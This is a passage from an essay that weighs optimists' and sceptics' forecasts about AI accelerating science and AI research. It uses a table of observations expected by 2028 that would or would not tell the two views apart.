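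Other predictions were too bold. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That window is still open, but in June 2026 Amodei gave a timeline of "a year or two", which falls mostly after it. AI has passed the Nobel standard in parts of mathematics, but the prediction covered most disciplines, including biology. Narayanan points out that the forecast that AI would make software engineers obsolete once it wrote nearly all the code has also failed so far.

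The sceptics are harder to score because they give fewer dates and thresholds. Acemoglu does give a number, and has kept it roughly the same since 2024, but 0.55 percent over ten years is only about 0.055 percentage points a year. A change that small would take nearly 4,000 years to distinguish from the usual noise in TFP. Ordinary growth therefore could not confirm his estimate, although a large boom could refute it. *Could AI slow science?* gives no level of progress that would refute its argument.

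None of the people discussed here has gone from optimist to sceptic or the reverse, but some have changed their views. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but they still expect bottlenecks later. Requarth has become more doubtful. He started a column in The Transmitter to help scientists use AI thoughtfully in their writing, and says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay expressed doubts he had not fully admitted.

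### What each side should see by 2028

The table shows what each view implies for the end of 2028. Some entries are inferences from the writers' arguments rather than forecasts they made.

| Observation | If acceleration is coming | If the doubters are right | Would it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Well above twice the old rate and rising | No sudden change, even if AI does every defined task | Yes |
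| Human researchers at AI companies | Companies could do without them | Still essential for work between tasks | Yes |
| Papers by AI agents | Experts accept them | Experts may accept them too | Hardly |
| Length of new clinical trials | Starting to fall | Little change without institutional reform | Partly |
| Hours saved and papers published | Higher | Higher | No |
| Drug approvals and TFP | Close to current trends | Close to current trends | No |

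AI research offers the clearest test. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it by the end of that year. If that happened and progress stayed at about twice the old rate, Narayanan would be right that automating tasks causes no sudden change. If progress instead rose to five or ten times the old rate, it would be hard to argue that people were still the bottleneck.

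Neither outcome would settle what happens in biology or chemistry. Hassabis's latest forecast has AGI arriving between late 2028 and late 2029, and Amodei's 2024 forecast for medicine starts only when powerful AI arrives. Optimists could therefore see flat drug approvals in 2028 without changing their minds, and sceptics could see AI research advance rapidly and still expect laboratories and hospitals to slow progress in every other field.
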